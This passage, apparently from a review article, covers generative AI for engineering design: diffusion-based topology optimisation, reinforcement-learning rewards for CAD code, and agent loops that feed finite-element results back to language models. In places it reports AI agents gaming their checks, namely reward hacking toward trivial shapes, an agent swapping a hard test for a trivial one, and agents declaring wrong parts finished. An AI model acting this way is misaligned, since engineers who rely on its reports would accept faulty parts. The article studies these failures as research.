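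The slopes measure how the predictions change when a pixel gets slightly more material. Suppose the model's proposed density for one pixel is 0.30, with a variance of 0.04, and the surrogate's predicted compliance falls by 2 units per unit of density. With λ₁ = 1, guidance raises the density by 0.08, to 0.38. The surrogates have to work on noisy images, so Mazé and Ahmed trained them on such images and applied guidance only after the noise had dropped below a set level.

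Compared with a leading GAN, TopoDiff reduced the average compliance error by a factor of eight and the number of infeasible structures by a factor of eleven. However, its surrogate guidance only changes the probabilities at each denoising step, so it doesn't guarantee a feasible structure. Raising the guidance weights λ₁ and λ₂ steers generation more strongly towards structures with good surrogate scores, but some of those scores may be wrong.

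### Adding the governing equation to the loss

A surrogate is unnecessary where the physical equation itself is available. Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*, had their model generate the displacements of a structure together with its shape. For a correct pair, the finite-element equation K·u = f holds. The difference K·u − f, called the residual, measures how far a generated pair violates it. The training loss is the average of

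λ(t) × (actual design − predicted design)² + (c / 2Σ(t)) × residual²

where t is the noise level, Σ(t) is the variance of the denoising step at that level, and c sets the overall weight of the physics. Because Σ(t) shrinks as the noise disappears, the residual counts most in the final steps.

The reason for this schedule is that, from a very noisy image, the model can only predict an average of the possible designs, which may be invalid even if each of them is valid, as with the 4.5 and 6.5 mm strips. Penalising that average would conflict with the part of the loss that trains the model to predict it. Bastek and colleagues call this mismatch the Jensen gap. As an alternative, they take two quick denoising steps and compute the residual of the result, which is closer to an actual design. On a fluid-flow problem, this lengthened training by 69%, compared with 23% for using the average.

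On that problem, flow through porous ground, both versions reduced the residual about a hundredfold, but on 30,000 SIMP structures they reduced it by only about a third. The table compares errors relative to SIMP for supports included in training and for new ones. A negative compliance error means the structure was stiffer than SIMP's.

| Model | Median compliance error, known supports | Mean volume error, known supports | Median compliance error, new supports | Mean volume error, new supports |
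|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | −0.2% | 2.93% | 0.3% | 2.80% |
| TopoDiff with guidance | 0.83% | 1.49% | 1.82% | 1.80% |
| Physics-informed diffusion | 0.06% | 2.25% | 0.56% | 1.91% |

The ordinary model did surprisingly well on stiffness, partly because it missed its material target by more, and extra material makes a structure stiffer. Failures also don't show up in the medians, because up to half the structures could be useless without changing them.

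A small residual means that the deformation nearly satisfies K·u = f, which is a narrower claim than "physics-informed" suggests. The equation describes how a structure deforms, whether or not the structure is good enough, so the IPE 240 beam that sagged too far satisfies it exactly. Bastek and colleagues therefore added separate terms for the volume of material and, with a tiny weight, for compliance. The residual and the added terms are all penalties in an average, so a particular design can still do badly on any of them. The method also requires a regular grid, which limits it to simple shapes.

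### Topology generators since 2025

Later work reduced the typical error further but did not always improve the worst cases. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) runs diffusion on a compressed version of the structure. Its average compliance error was 34% lower than that of the best alternative when designs with more than 30% error were excluded. However, this excluded 6.2% of its designs, compared with 2.56% for TopoDiff. An engineer who checks every design might accept that trade-off, since a large error is easy to catch, but the average would mislead an engineer who relies on it.

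In 2025, Heyrani Nobari and colleagues took up a more basic criticism of the field, that models had trained on too few arrangements of supports. Many had trained on only 42, and none on more than 210, so a test on "new" supports covered little of what an engineer might ask for. The team's own dataset has about 2 million arrangements. On established benchmarks, their model's compliance error was up to ten times lower than that of earlier models. Training on more data widened the range of problems it could handle, but the model still failed often on the fully random problems described in the first section.

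Papers from 2026 still measure their models against SIMP. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* found that most of its model's designs were slightly less stiff than SIMP's, but a substantial number were stiffer, and several were stiffer while using less material. A model can outperform SIMP because SIMP can settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a better one exists. *TopoMamba* (2026) trains on 30,000 structures, tests on 1,800 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar problems, and reports both mean and median errors. *Learning to Think in Physics* (2026), which continues the work on residuals, likewise tests separately on 1,500 familiar problems and 1,500 with unfamiliar supports.

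### Rewarding designs that pass

Guidance and residuals both need gradients, which are hard to get from a CAD program because changing one line of code can add a hole to the part or make the program crash. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished design.

Most recent CAD work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several programs for the same request, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the programs that scored above the group's average more likely. In the standard version, each program's advantage is

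(its score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The choice of score is the difficult part. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, trained a model to turn a picture of a part into a CadQuery program. They warn that rewarding programs merely for running leads to reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of improving the design. In this case the model drifts towards simple shapes such as a cube, which always runs. Their score is

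0.1 × (program runs) + 0.3 × (design relations matched in the code) + 1.0 × (overlap with the true shape)

A program that runs but produces only a cube still earns 0.1, but a better match can earn up to 1.3 more. The design relations, such as mirrored or repeated features, come from comparing the program's text with a reference program's.

Average overlap rose only slightly, from 0.717 after ordinary training on example programs to 0.734, and the share of programs that failed to run fell from 1% to 0%. Rewarding only execution and overlap reduced the overlap from 0.717 to 0.700. On a harder dataset, overlap improved more, from 0.443 to 0.507, but 23% of the programs still failed. All these checks concern geometry, so a bracket could match its picture perfectly and still be too weak.

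### PhyCAD: tasks and verifier

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, put FEA into the reward. They started from about 110,000 existing CadQuery programs and turned each usable one into a design task:

1. A script finds the two surfaces whose centres are farthest apart and draws an axis between them.
2. It fixes the surfaces at one end of the axis and pulls on those at the other end with a total force of 100 kN, about the weight of 10 tonnes. The material is always the same structural steel.
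3. FEA gives the stress, displacement and mass of the original part. Each value, increased by 10% and rounded up, becomes a limit.
4. The script removes the dimensions from the description and gives only a coarse range for the overall length, width and height, such as 0.25 to 0.5 m.

The model must then write a program for a part that fits the description, stays within the limits and is as light as possible. Every task has at least one solution, the original part. Of the 77,067 parts that passed through the process, Cui and colleagues used 11,024, with their programs, for supervised training and 62,670, without programs, for reinforcement learning. They kept the other 3,373 for testing.

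The verifier assigns each program a level:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program does not produce a valid solid |
| 1 | The solid has the wrong overall size or lacks a required feature |
| 2 | The geometry passes, but FEA fails or the part exceeds a limit |
| 3 | The part meets all requirements |

A flat reward would add up the scores for size, stress, displacement and mass. A part with half the permitted mass could then outscore a feasible one although its stress was over the limit. Cui and colleagues rank by level first:

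advantage = (level − average level of the group) + 0.25 × (rank within the level, from −1 to 1)

Suppose four programs reach levels 3, 2, 2 and 0. The average is 1.75, so the first term of the formula gives 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −1.75. If one of the two level-2 parts comes closer to all its limits than the other, the second term separates their advantages into 0.50 and 0.00. Rank can change an advantage by at most 0.25 in either direction, and levels are 1 apart, so a part at a lower level never overtakes one at a higher level in the training signal, though this guarantees nothing about the designs themselves.

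Within level 2, a value inside its limit scores 1, and a value outside it scores the limit divided by the value. A stress 20% over the limit therefore scores 0.83, and lowering an already acceptable stress doesn't raise the score. Parts at level 3 rank higher for lower mass and for safety margins of up to 10%.

### PhyCAD: results

The table shows the share of the 3,373 test tasks in which a model's part met all geometric and physical requirements.

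| Model | No extra training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.1% | 37.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7% | 36.6% | 55.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% | 28.7% | 44.6% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.6% | 26.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 21.8% | 39.5% |

Much larger models without this training did worse: 15.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 7.3% for Claude Opus 5. They answered directly, without a chance to run FEA and revise (covered in the next section). The comparison therefore shows how much practice on this kind of task helps a small model, but gives little evidence of what the larger models could do with engineering tools.

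Even the best model failed 42% of the tasks. It met the displacement limit in 84% of all tasks and the stress limit in 81%, but it met all three physical limits in only 59%. Presumably many of its parts were stiff and strong enough because they were too heavy.

The comparison of reward schemes, all starting from the same supervised Qwen2.5-3B, is the most informative part of the study:

| Training | Valid solid | Overall size correct | All requirements met |
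|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 90.1% | 65.2% | 21.8% |
| Flat reward | 98.4% | 60.9% | 18.8% |
| Reward by level | 98.6% | 88.5% | 39.5% |
| Geometry, then physics, then levels | 99.2% | 92.1% | 42.0% |

With the flat reward, more programs produced a valid solid but fewer produced a feasible design. Arranging the same FEA results by level nearly doubled the share of feasible designs. Adding separate stages for geometry and physics raised that share by another 2.5 percentage points but required much more training.

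The physical limits are unusual. One example task caps stress at 3.9 MPa, a sixtieth of the yield strength of S235 steel, so a part could be stressed to many times that limit without risk of bending permanently. The tasks test whether a model can match an existing part's stiffness and mass from a description, but rarely whether the part would survive its load.

The verifier also ignores the most highly stressed 1% of the material. Such a rule is reasonable because the calculated stress at a sharp inner corner keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. In a 270 kg part, however, it exempts up to 2.7 kg of steel. The exemption hardly matters when the stress limits are this far below the yield strength, but with a limit close to the yield strength, a crack could start in the exempted material.

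Cui and colleagues trained and tested with the same verifier, so any part that passes because of a gap in the verifier counts as a success in both. Reinforcement learning rewards every pass, including false ones, and could therefore raise the false-pass rate along with the share of feasible designs. The study also did not test conditions outside its own setup, such as bending, several load cases or aluminium. Training only on parts pulled along one axis does not require a model to learn how they bend.

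### What "feasible" means when a surrogate decides

Sisk and Du (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Generative Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Takeoff Trajectory Design*, describe their method as "100% feasible". It plans motor power and wing angle over time so that the Airbus Vahana, an electric aircraft with tilting wings, takes off using as little energy as possible. The aircraft must reach a given height, distance and speed without dipping below the ground or accelerating at more than 0.3 g.

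They first trained an ordinary GAN on 1,099 optimal take-offs. Only 4.6% of the take-offs it generated met all the constraints. They then used surrogate models to pick out 10,601 feasible take-offs from that GAN's output and trained a new generator on them. Whenever the surrogate predicted too high a peak acceleration, the new generator's loss increased by

(predicted peak acceleration − 0.3)²

Of the 30,000 take-offs that this generator produced at random, 98.85% met the constraints and about 345 did not. The "100%" success rate applies to the optimised take-offs that Sisk and Du selected from the generator's range. The study establishes a high success rate in a sample, but does not guarantee that every output will meet the constraints.

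The percentage also depends on how the samples are checked. Surrogate models labelled the training data and calculated the penalty, and the paper mentions no simulation of the 30,000 samples. The surrogates were about 99% accurate or better on test data. But an energy-saving take-off accelerates as hard as the rules allow, so optimisation leads to plans near the limit, where a small surrogate error can change whether a plan passes. The penalty covered only acceleration, so the generator had to learn the other four constraints from the examples.

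A surrogate model with good average accuracy can still be wrong about the designs an optimiser selects. For *EngiBench*, a collection of design problems with simulators, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates for an electrical power converter and used them to search for the best designs. When they checked those designs with the circuit simulator, the results differed sharply from the surrogates' predictions in all 10 runs. They attribute this mainly to the output's voltage ripple, which takes extreme values in a few designs and is hard to approximate.

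Sisk and Du's main gain was speed. Finding the best take-off took 2.2 seconds with the new generator, compared with 21.9 seconds with the ordinary GAN and 533 seconds with the conventional optimiser running the full simulation. The new generator's take-off used 1,891 Wh, 0.4% more than the conventional optimum of 1,884 Wh. The ordinary GAN's take-off used less energy, 1,793 Wh, but exceeded the acceleration limit by 4.7%. In a less successful run with another optimiser, it reached 1,343 Wh by exceeding the limit by 23.5%. These results cover one aircraft, with mass varied by up to 15% and propulsive efficiency by up to 10%. A heavier version would need new simulations to establish whether its take-offs were feasible.

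### Constraints that hold by construction

Generators don't need training to meet some constraints because the design format enforces them, as when a CAD program contains the exact tube diameter. Felten and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea on wing sections. An ordinary GAN placed the points of the outline independently, and 30% of its wing sections were so jagged that the simulation failed. A GAN that draws smooth curves reduced the failures to 1.4%. The remaining failures show that a usable shape requires more than smoothness.

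Another option is to put a solver inside the generator. De Campos and colleagues describe GenCO, which passes designs through an optimisation routine that enforces hard constraints. A related method moves each half-finished design to the nearest feasible one. Bastek and colleagues note that this requires knowing the feasible set, which engineers generally don't know for constraints that involve a physical equation. These methods work well for limits on width, volume or spacing, but a stress limit usually still needs an FEA of the finished part.

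### Whether the training pays for itself

A generator takes seconds or less, but someone first has to compute its training data. If each of D training examples took the conventional optimiser t seconds, training took T seconds and the generator takes g seconds per design, the generator saves computing time only after

(D × t + T) / (t − g)

designs. If g is small, this is at least D. For the take-off study, 1,099 optimal examples at 533 seconds each would have taken about 163 hours. The generator would have to plan about 1,100 take-offs to recover that time, even before counting the 9,453 simulations for the surrogates. For the 2.2 million structures of Heyrani Nobari and colleagues, the break-even point is above 2 million designs. At 69 seconds each, the structures would have taken one machine almost five years, though coarser grids are faster.

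The calculation undervalues generators in one respect. Many computers can produce training data in parallel and in advance, and a published model can serve thousands of users. An engineer who moves a load and wants to see a new structure at once benefits from a half-second answer, however much computing was needed in total. PhyCAD's main training stage, which used reinforcement learning, needed no finished designs, but a single pass through its tasks, with four programs each, means about 250,000 checks. Cui and colleagues compared their models only with other language models. A conventional optimiser that varied the dimensions of a part until it passed FEA would have been a useful comparison.

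Generators look worse on EngiBench. Felten and colleagues trained three standard generators on beams and heat conductors, with a limit on the volume of material, and counted any excess as a violation. Nearly all of the diffusion model's designs exceeded the limit, as did 68 to 75% of those from the best model, a GAN that took the requirements as inputs. By this standard, a model with an average volume error of 2%, like those in the earlier table, could also fail most of the time. Felten and colleagues used basic models with short training to demonstrate the benchmark, so these models don't represent the best available.

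The benchmark also measures what a generator contributes as a starting point for a conventional optimiser. It adds up the gap between the current design and the best known one over every step of the refinement:

cumulative gap = sum over all steps of (current result − best known result)

A generator does well on this measure if the optimiser quickly reaches a good design from its output, even if that output is blurry or slightly invalid. On the beam and heat problems, both GANs had smaller gaps than the diffusion model, but on an optical problem the diffusion model had the smallest. Felten and colleagues did not include an optimiser run from a plain starting shape in that comparison, so it ranks the generators but does not show that any of them saved work.

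Heyrani Nobari and colleagues provide better evidence of saved computation, because the ten rounds of refinement they added to each design are only 2 to 5% of a full SIMP run. Some designs still failed afterwards. One FEA measures a design's compliance, but recognising those failures also requires a rough idea of the achievable compliance or a limit the engineer set beforehand.

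## Loop experiments: returning finite-element results to the generator

A language model can use an FEA result without retraining, because a program can add the result to the model's next prompt. Son and colleagues published the most detailed test of such a loop, Hephaestus-CCX, in May 2026. It is a set of 50 engineering briefs with automatic checks.

### Fifty briefs and their checks

Twenty of the briefs ask for a single part and 30 for an assembly. Son and colleagues chose them from 466 briefs they had written from patents, supplier datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions. Briefs in this pool have about six requirements on average, such as limits on stress, mass or natural frequency, and a script can check each one. The team ran every brief's checks on a hand-built part and kept the brief if each check returned a result. This shows that the checks run, but not that any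 design can pass all of them.

For each brief, the agent submits a STEP file and a list of selectors that identify the surfaces where supports and loads apply. The FEA is a hard verifier, but part of its input comes from the agent. The hidden analysis files fix the forces, so the agent can't reduce them, but it chooses which surfaces they act on. For some checks, it also supplies data such as the mass.

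### The off-road frame

The brief for the off-road vehicle frame specifies tubes 25.4 mm in diameter with walls 3.05 mm thick. It also requires gussets to reinforce the joints, and tabs and mounts to hold the suspension and engine. The frame must survive impacts of 4 to 6 g, a rollover and a 3.5 g bump at a wheel hub.

Before writing any CAD code, the agent can prepare a blueprint, a text file that fixes the materials, dimensions and interfaces. The blueprint that Son and colleagues published for the frame has eight groups of tubes, including the main hoop (the arch behind the driver), the side-impact members and the roof bracing. It records a yield strength of 370 MPa and a safety factor of 1.5, which give the stress limit of 246.7 MPa. One suspension tab is a 40 × 30 mm plate, 6 mm thick, with a 10 mm bolt hole.

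The blueprint appears to contain a serious mistake in the orientation of the main hoop. The x axis points forwards and the y axis points to the driver's right, and the side-impact tubes correctly run along x. But the main hoop measures 920 mm in x and only 100 mm in y, so it stands lengthwise instead of across the vehicle, unless it has its own, unstated axes. The hoop would still pass a check of tube diameter. FEA might expose the error if some tubes no longer met, but a stress figure alone wouldn't identify the cause.

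Suppose the FEA report on a frame gives a buckling load factor of 1.1 in the rollover case, where the minimum is 1.5. The agent can't choose a thicker tube, because the brief fixes the size. But the buckling load of a straight tube is inversely proportional to the square of its unsupported length, so a brace that shortens this length by 15% would raise the factor to about 1.5. The brace also adds weight and directs force into other tubes, so every other check has to run again. The frame was not among the nine briefs that an agent eventually solved.

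### First attempts and one round of feedback

Son and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement of its brief. After receiving FEA reports, the models revised their designs, and one of the 400 revisions passed. When GPT-5.5 ran in a different agent program, OpenCode, it solved one brief on the first attempt, so the first-attempt results depend partly on the software around the model.

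The average share of requirements met rose more clearly. The table averages the two effort levels.

| Model (May 2026) | Single parts, first attempt | Single parts, after one report | Assemblies, first attempt | Assemblies, after one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 39% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 40% | 9% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 30% | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 31% | 9% | 22% |

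Giving the agents one report raised the share of requirements met by an average of 13.4 percentage points, with gains of 18.8 for the GPT models and 8.0 for the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 made the best first attempts at single parts but did not improve on them, so producing a good first design and using a report seem to be separate skills. No group of agents tried again without a report, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. The measure is also generous, because a part that meets five of six requirements scores 83% even if it breaks under its load.

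Revision may also help because editing a design is easier than creating one. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, August 2026) gave eight models from 2025 and 2026 both tasks for the same 300 parts, with one try and no feedback. Of the 2,400 new CAD programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those met the engineering requirements. The models made the requested change to an existing program without damaging the rest of the part in 66% of cases, but only 30% of their own new programs still produced a correct part when one dimension changed. In a closed loop, later attempts are edits, but the agent has to edit its own faulty program rather than a working one.

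### Up to ten attempts

The longest run used GPT-5.5, lasted from 2 to 6 May 2026 and allowed ten attempts per brief. The model worked for an average of 68 minutes on each brief. By the end, its designs met 60.5% of their requirements on average, and nine of the 50 met all of them.

Son and colleagues compare the 60.5% with an earlier score of 38.8%, which GPT-5.5 reached after two attempts. Its first attempts had scored about 16%, so a single report raised the score about as much as everything that came later. In the longest run, the agent also wrote blueprints, received rendered images from the second attempt onwards and got more detailed FEA reports after the sixth. The rise from 38.8% to 60.5% therefore reflects these changes as well as the extra attempts, and the team did not repeat the run to measure random variation.

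If the agent met each requirement independently at a rate of 60.5%, about 5% of designs, or two or three of the 50, would meet six requirements at once. Nine did, so the agent's successes were concentrated in certain briefs.

### What changed in the nine designs

Son and colleagues compared each passing design with an earlier version that had failed:

| Design | Problem in the earlier version | Main change |
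|---|---|---|
| Steel column | Too slender for its compression, bending and deflection limits | Four corner members joined by braces |
| Roll-protection frame for a human-powered vehicle | Far too heavy | Thinner rectangular members |
| Tool arm for a farm robot | High stress, deflection and mass; unclear load surfaces | Hollow box beam with broad end faces |
| Launcher for a competition robot | High stress; mesh failures | Simpler one-piece body |
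| Racing-car roll cage | High stress; unstable analysis | Lighter tube layout, plus data on tubes and mounts |
| Spacecraft panel | More than ten times too heavy per square metre | Same outline, lower density |
| Tube for an artificial leg | Missing labels for force and fatigue results | Correct labels and a little less material |
| Two structures from Japanese briefs | No mass figure that the checker could find | Mass data under the expected labels |

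The steel column is the best evidence of engineering ability. The agent that designed it had to add strength without exceeding a weight limit, and did so by moving the material outwards into four corners and bracing them, as an engineer might. The roll-protection frame and the tool arm also required a trade-off between weight and stiffness.

The launcher is harder to judge. Removing fine details can reduce the actual stress and makes the mesh more reliable. But the paper calls the new version a "surrogate", and checks of strength and deformation can't show that it would still work as a launcher.

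The spacecraft panel's mass fell from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre. In solid aluminium, that would mean reducing the thickness from 26 mm to 1.6 mm. The agent instead modelled the panel as a uniform material equivalent to a sandwich of two thin skins around a light core. Spacecraft engineers use sandwich panels, so the idea is sound, but an analysis of an equivalent uniform material can't show whether the skins would peel off the core.

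The last three designs in the table were already strong or stiff enough. The checker had rejected them because it could not find a number under the right label, and the agent fixed the label. This is useful to a company that depends on such data, but it requires knowledge of a file format rather than mechanics. Because these failures were false rejections, the first-attempt scores understate the quality of the designs, and the later gains overstate how much the designs improved.

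Supplied data can also cause false passes. If a checker accepts whatever mass the agent reports, a part that is too heavy can pass because the figure is wrong. For the two Japanese structures, the agent calculated the mass from the mesh, which avoids this problem as long as the density is right. Five of the nine passes involved changes to the load-bearing structure, or five of 50 briefs in one run of one model.

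### The same system with and without FEA

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, makes a more direct comparison. Its system has four agents: a planner that turns the load case into modelling steps, a CAD engineer that writes the CadQuery program, a geometry reviewer that checks the shape, and a structural reviewer that runs FEA and reports the stresses. The agents have up to ten rounds and cannot alter the calculated results.

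The team wrote 20 load cases and varied each with five sizes and five levels of force, for a total of 500. The variations matter because strength is not proportional to size. Doubling every dimension of a bracket cuts the stress under the same force to a quarter. The goal was a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible.

With FEA feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) fell within the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) when the reviewers could judge only a design's appearance. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008), but the samples are small and unequal, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 48 to 69% and 11 to 41%. The paper doesn't explain how 500 load cases, four models and three runs of each led to samples of 83 and 27 designs.

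The results by model, all of them from late 2025, are in the next table. "Too weak" means a safety factor below 2.

| Model | In range with FEA | Too weak with FEA | In range without FEA | Too weak without FEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

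The percentages with FEA are inconsistent, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of designs per model that add up to 49 of 83. The percentages without FEA do add up, and they imply that 17 of the 27 designs were too strong and only four were too weak. The feedback therefore mainly saved material. Weak designs matter more for safety, but the evidence on them is limited. Their share fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the comparison groups for these models contained only seven and six designs.

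A design can have a safety factor in the target range and still be infeasible. Each load case sets a space that the part must stay inside, and 85.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs broke that limit, by an average of 39.6% of the permitted volume. The violation rates were 32.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper doesn't give the share of designs that met both the strength target and the space limit. Berger and colleagues blame the violations and the frequent disconnected parts on the models' limited spatial reasoning.

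Loops can reach higher compliance rates when the rules are narrower. In August 2026, *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* reported 56.8% compliance without a loop and 98.6% with one.

### Topology optimisation as the alternative

Engineers can already turn a load case into a shape with topology optimisation. When Berger and colleagues ran it on their own dataset, it took 18.6 seconds on average, compared with 28.7 seconds for their agents. However, they give 28.7 seconds elsewhere as the time for one round, and the agents needed an average of 2.5 to 6.0 rounds, depending on the model. A complete run would then take about 72 to 172 seconds, roughly four to nine times as long as the optimiser.

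The comparison isn't entirely fair to topology optimisation either, because the team stopped it after ten iterations, whereas a full SIMP run takes hundreds. They also did not compare the weight or stiffness of the resulting parts, which topology optimisation is meant to improve.

The agents' advantage is that they produce an editable CAD program, for 2 to 20 US cents per round. Topology optimisation produces a mesh or a grid of small blocks, which usually has to be redrawn in CAD software before anyone can change a hole or a wall thickness. If redrawing takes an engineer an hour, a two-minute difference in computing time hardly matters.

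### Pass/fail verdicts and measured failures

In the ten-attempt run by Son and colleagues, the FEA report at first listed only which requirements had passed or failed. After the sixth attempt, it also gave the size of each failure and the load case or surface involved, and the average score rose sharply. The timing suggests that measurements help, but no parallel run continued with pass/fail results alone.

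Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, made that comparison in October 2026 with much newer models. Their 46 tasks ask for mechanisms such as clamps, locks and clocks. The simulator treats most parts as rigid, so it can test whether a latch catches but not whether it snaps. A GPT-6 Astra agent adapts fixed test templates to each finished design, and a program decides from the recorded forces and positions whether the design passes. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 32 of the 46 tasks. For two other models, the team varied the support available during design:

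| Support during design (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Simulator, with tests chosen by the agent | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Prepared tests, pass/fail verdicts only | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Prepared tests, measured failures, no images | 20 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Prepared tests, measured failures and images | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

GPT-6 Astra solved no tasks partly because it stopped early. In 43 of the 46 runs it submitted a partial result, with a median of 138 of its 180 minutes left, and these submissions often cited a lack of evidence for another revision. Grok 4.6 is a cleaner comparison because it used all its time in 36 runs and still solved only eight tasks.

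A measurement is more useful to the agent than a bare "fail" because it can show which part of a test went wrong. In one case, a gripper designed by Claude Fable 5.1 picked up an object correctly, but the object tipped over on release, so the second grasp missed and registered 0 N instead of the required 10 N. The agent widened the gripping pads and the support, and lowered the permitted input force from 50 to 35 N. The second grasp then reached 14.4 N.

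Prepared tests also prevent an agent from dropping a difficult check. When Grok 4.6 chose its own tests for a ratchet screwdriver, a two-stroke test under load produced invalid numbers. The agent replaced it with a much shorter test that no longer checked whether the screwdriver drove anything, although it described the result as preliminary.

Measurements can be far more detailed than a list of margins. In November, *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) described a loop for redesigning a stent in which the agent can query the results at every node of the mesh. But more detail is not always easier to use. When Berger and colleagues removed the planner and the reviewers and gave raw FEA results to a single agent, the average number of rounds rose from 4.4 to 10.8. These figures are only a rough indication, because the change removed the planning as well as the summaries, and an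 average above the stated limit of ten rounds is hard to explain.

### Images and longer reasoning

Son and colleagues also let agents look at 21 rendered views of their designs, including close-ups and see-through images. The views raised the share of requirements the GPT models met by 6.3 percentage points on average, while blueprints raised it by 0.3. For Claude models, blueprints raised the share by 3.9 points.

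More images did not always improve the result. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 rebuilt existing assemblies from descriptions, and the team scored the match in outer dimensions from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.397 to 0.515 with seven views and to 0.505 with 21.

An image can show a misplaced hole, but so can a program that measures the geometry. An image can't show that a panel is too dense or that a mass label is missing. In the October 2026 runs by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved two fewer tasks without images, and Grok 4.6 solved one fewer. These differences could easily be chance, because each model solved nine or ten tasks only with images or only without them.

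Longer reasoning before the first submission did not help the May 2026 models. In the first attempts at Hephaestus-CCX, the higher effort setting scored 0.7 percentage points lower on average than the next one down, probably because an agent can't work out the peak stress in a complicated frame without running a finite-element calculation.

### Repeated attempts with and without records

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent solves more tasks when it can build on its earlier attempts. They gave Grok 4.6 up to eight attempts at each of 46 tasks, with up to three hours and full feedback in each attempt. The model solved 24 tasks at least once when every attempt started afresh, and 36 when later attempts could read the designs and test results of earlier ones.

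The fresh attempts succeeded 35% of the time, but seven of the 46 tasks were solved every time and 22 never were. If each task had had the same 35% chance, eight attempts would have solved all but one or two. Starting again therefore helped mainly with moderately difficult tasks, as the theory of repeated sampling predicts for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. With shared records, 12 more tasks were solved, which suggests that a record of past failures can help with some of the hard ones.

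### Loads that nobody wrote down

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the load cases or the test templates. An agent given only a general description may meet every listed requirement and still miss something obvious. In October 2026, in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues gave 12 written descriptions of parts and assemblies to GPT-6 Astra. All 12 results met the listed requirements and 11 were valid solids, but some had gaps or lacked mechanical connections that the list had not mentioned. The agent checked and revised its own work, which fixed some defects, left others and sometimes made the geometry worse. The complex cases took an average of 97.5 minutes, and the researchers did not run FEA on the results.

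Writing load cases is slow, so researchers have begun to give that job to agents too. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a system. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 receives a few words, such as "a park bench", and decides how people use the object, where it rests, what loads it carries and what it is made of. A solver then calculates how the object deforms, and the same software can also improve its shape. Fifty objects took an average of 6.5 minutes and cost an average of 1.30 US dollars each.

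The solver's results agreed fairly well with conventional FEA. Displacements typically differed by 4.6 to 6.6%. For 14 of the 47 objects, mostly ones with thin walls or narrow gaps, the difference exceeded 10% in at least one comparison.

The choice of loads is much harder to check, because no reference answer exists. Luo and colleagues asked two panels of language models to grade it. Both panels gave high grades to the supports and loads of 24 of the 50 objects, and at least one panel gave lower grades to the other 26. Agreement between the panels was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the lower grades are justified, further rounds of FEA would only adapt those objects to the wrong loads.

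## Measurement studies: how often agents call a wrong part or simulation finished

In many design loops, the agent decides when a part is finished. The engineer notices at once if the agent's program crashes, but may not notice until assembly that a neat flange the agent reported as done has its bolt holes in the wrong place. In *Done Is Not Correct* (November 2026), Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G call this a silent failure, meaning that the agent produces a valid solid and declares it finished, but the part fails at least one requirement. Their study counts how often this happens.

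### Thirteen parts and 122 checks

Five of the 13 specifications describe simple parts, such as a washer or a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Six combine several features, as in a stepped shaft or an L-bracket, and two ask for a change to an existing program. The agent writes its program in build123d, a Python CAD library. Software then measures the resulting solid exactly and checks the dimensions specified for that part, such as the radius, length and position of a hole, each against a stated tolerance. The specifications have 122 checks in all, and a correct reference part passes every check for its specification.

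Rodrigues and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **Single attempt:** the agent writes one program and sees no measurements.
- **Required measurement:** the software returns the dimensions of each version, and the agent can revise it within a limit of four turns. The software accepts a declaration that the part is finished only after the agent has received measurements of the final version.
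- **Separate checker:** one copy of the model plans the part, a second writes the program, and a third compares the measurements with the specification.

The software never shows the agent the tolerances or whether a check passed, so the agent has to compare the measurements with the specification itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every part three times, for a total of 156 attempts per arrangement.

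| Arrangement | Correct parts | Declared finished | Declared finished and correct | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 100 | 153 | 98 (64.1% of declared) | 22 (14.1% of attempts) |
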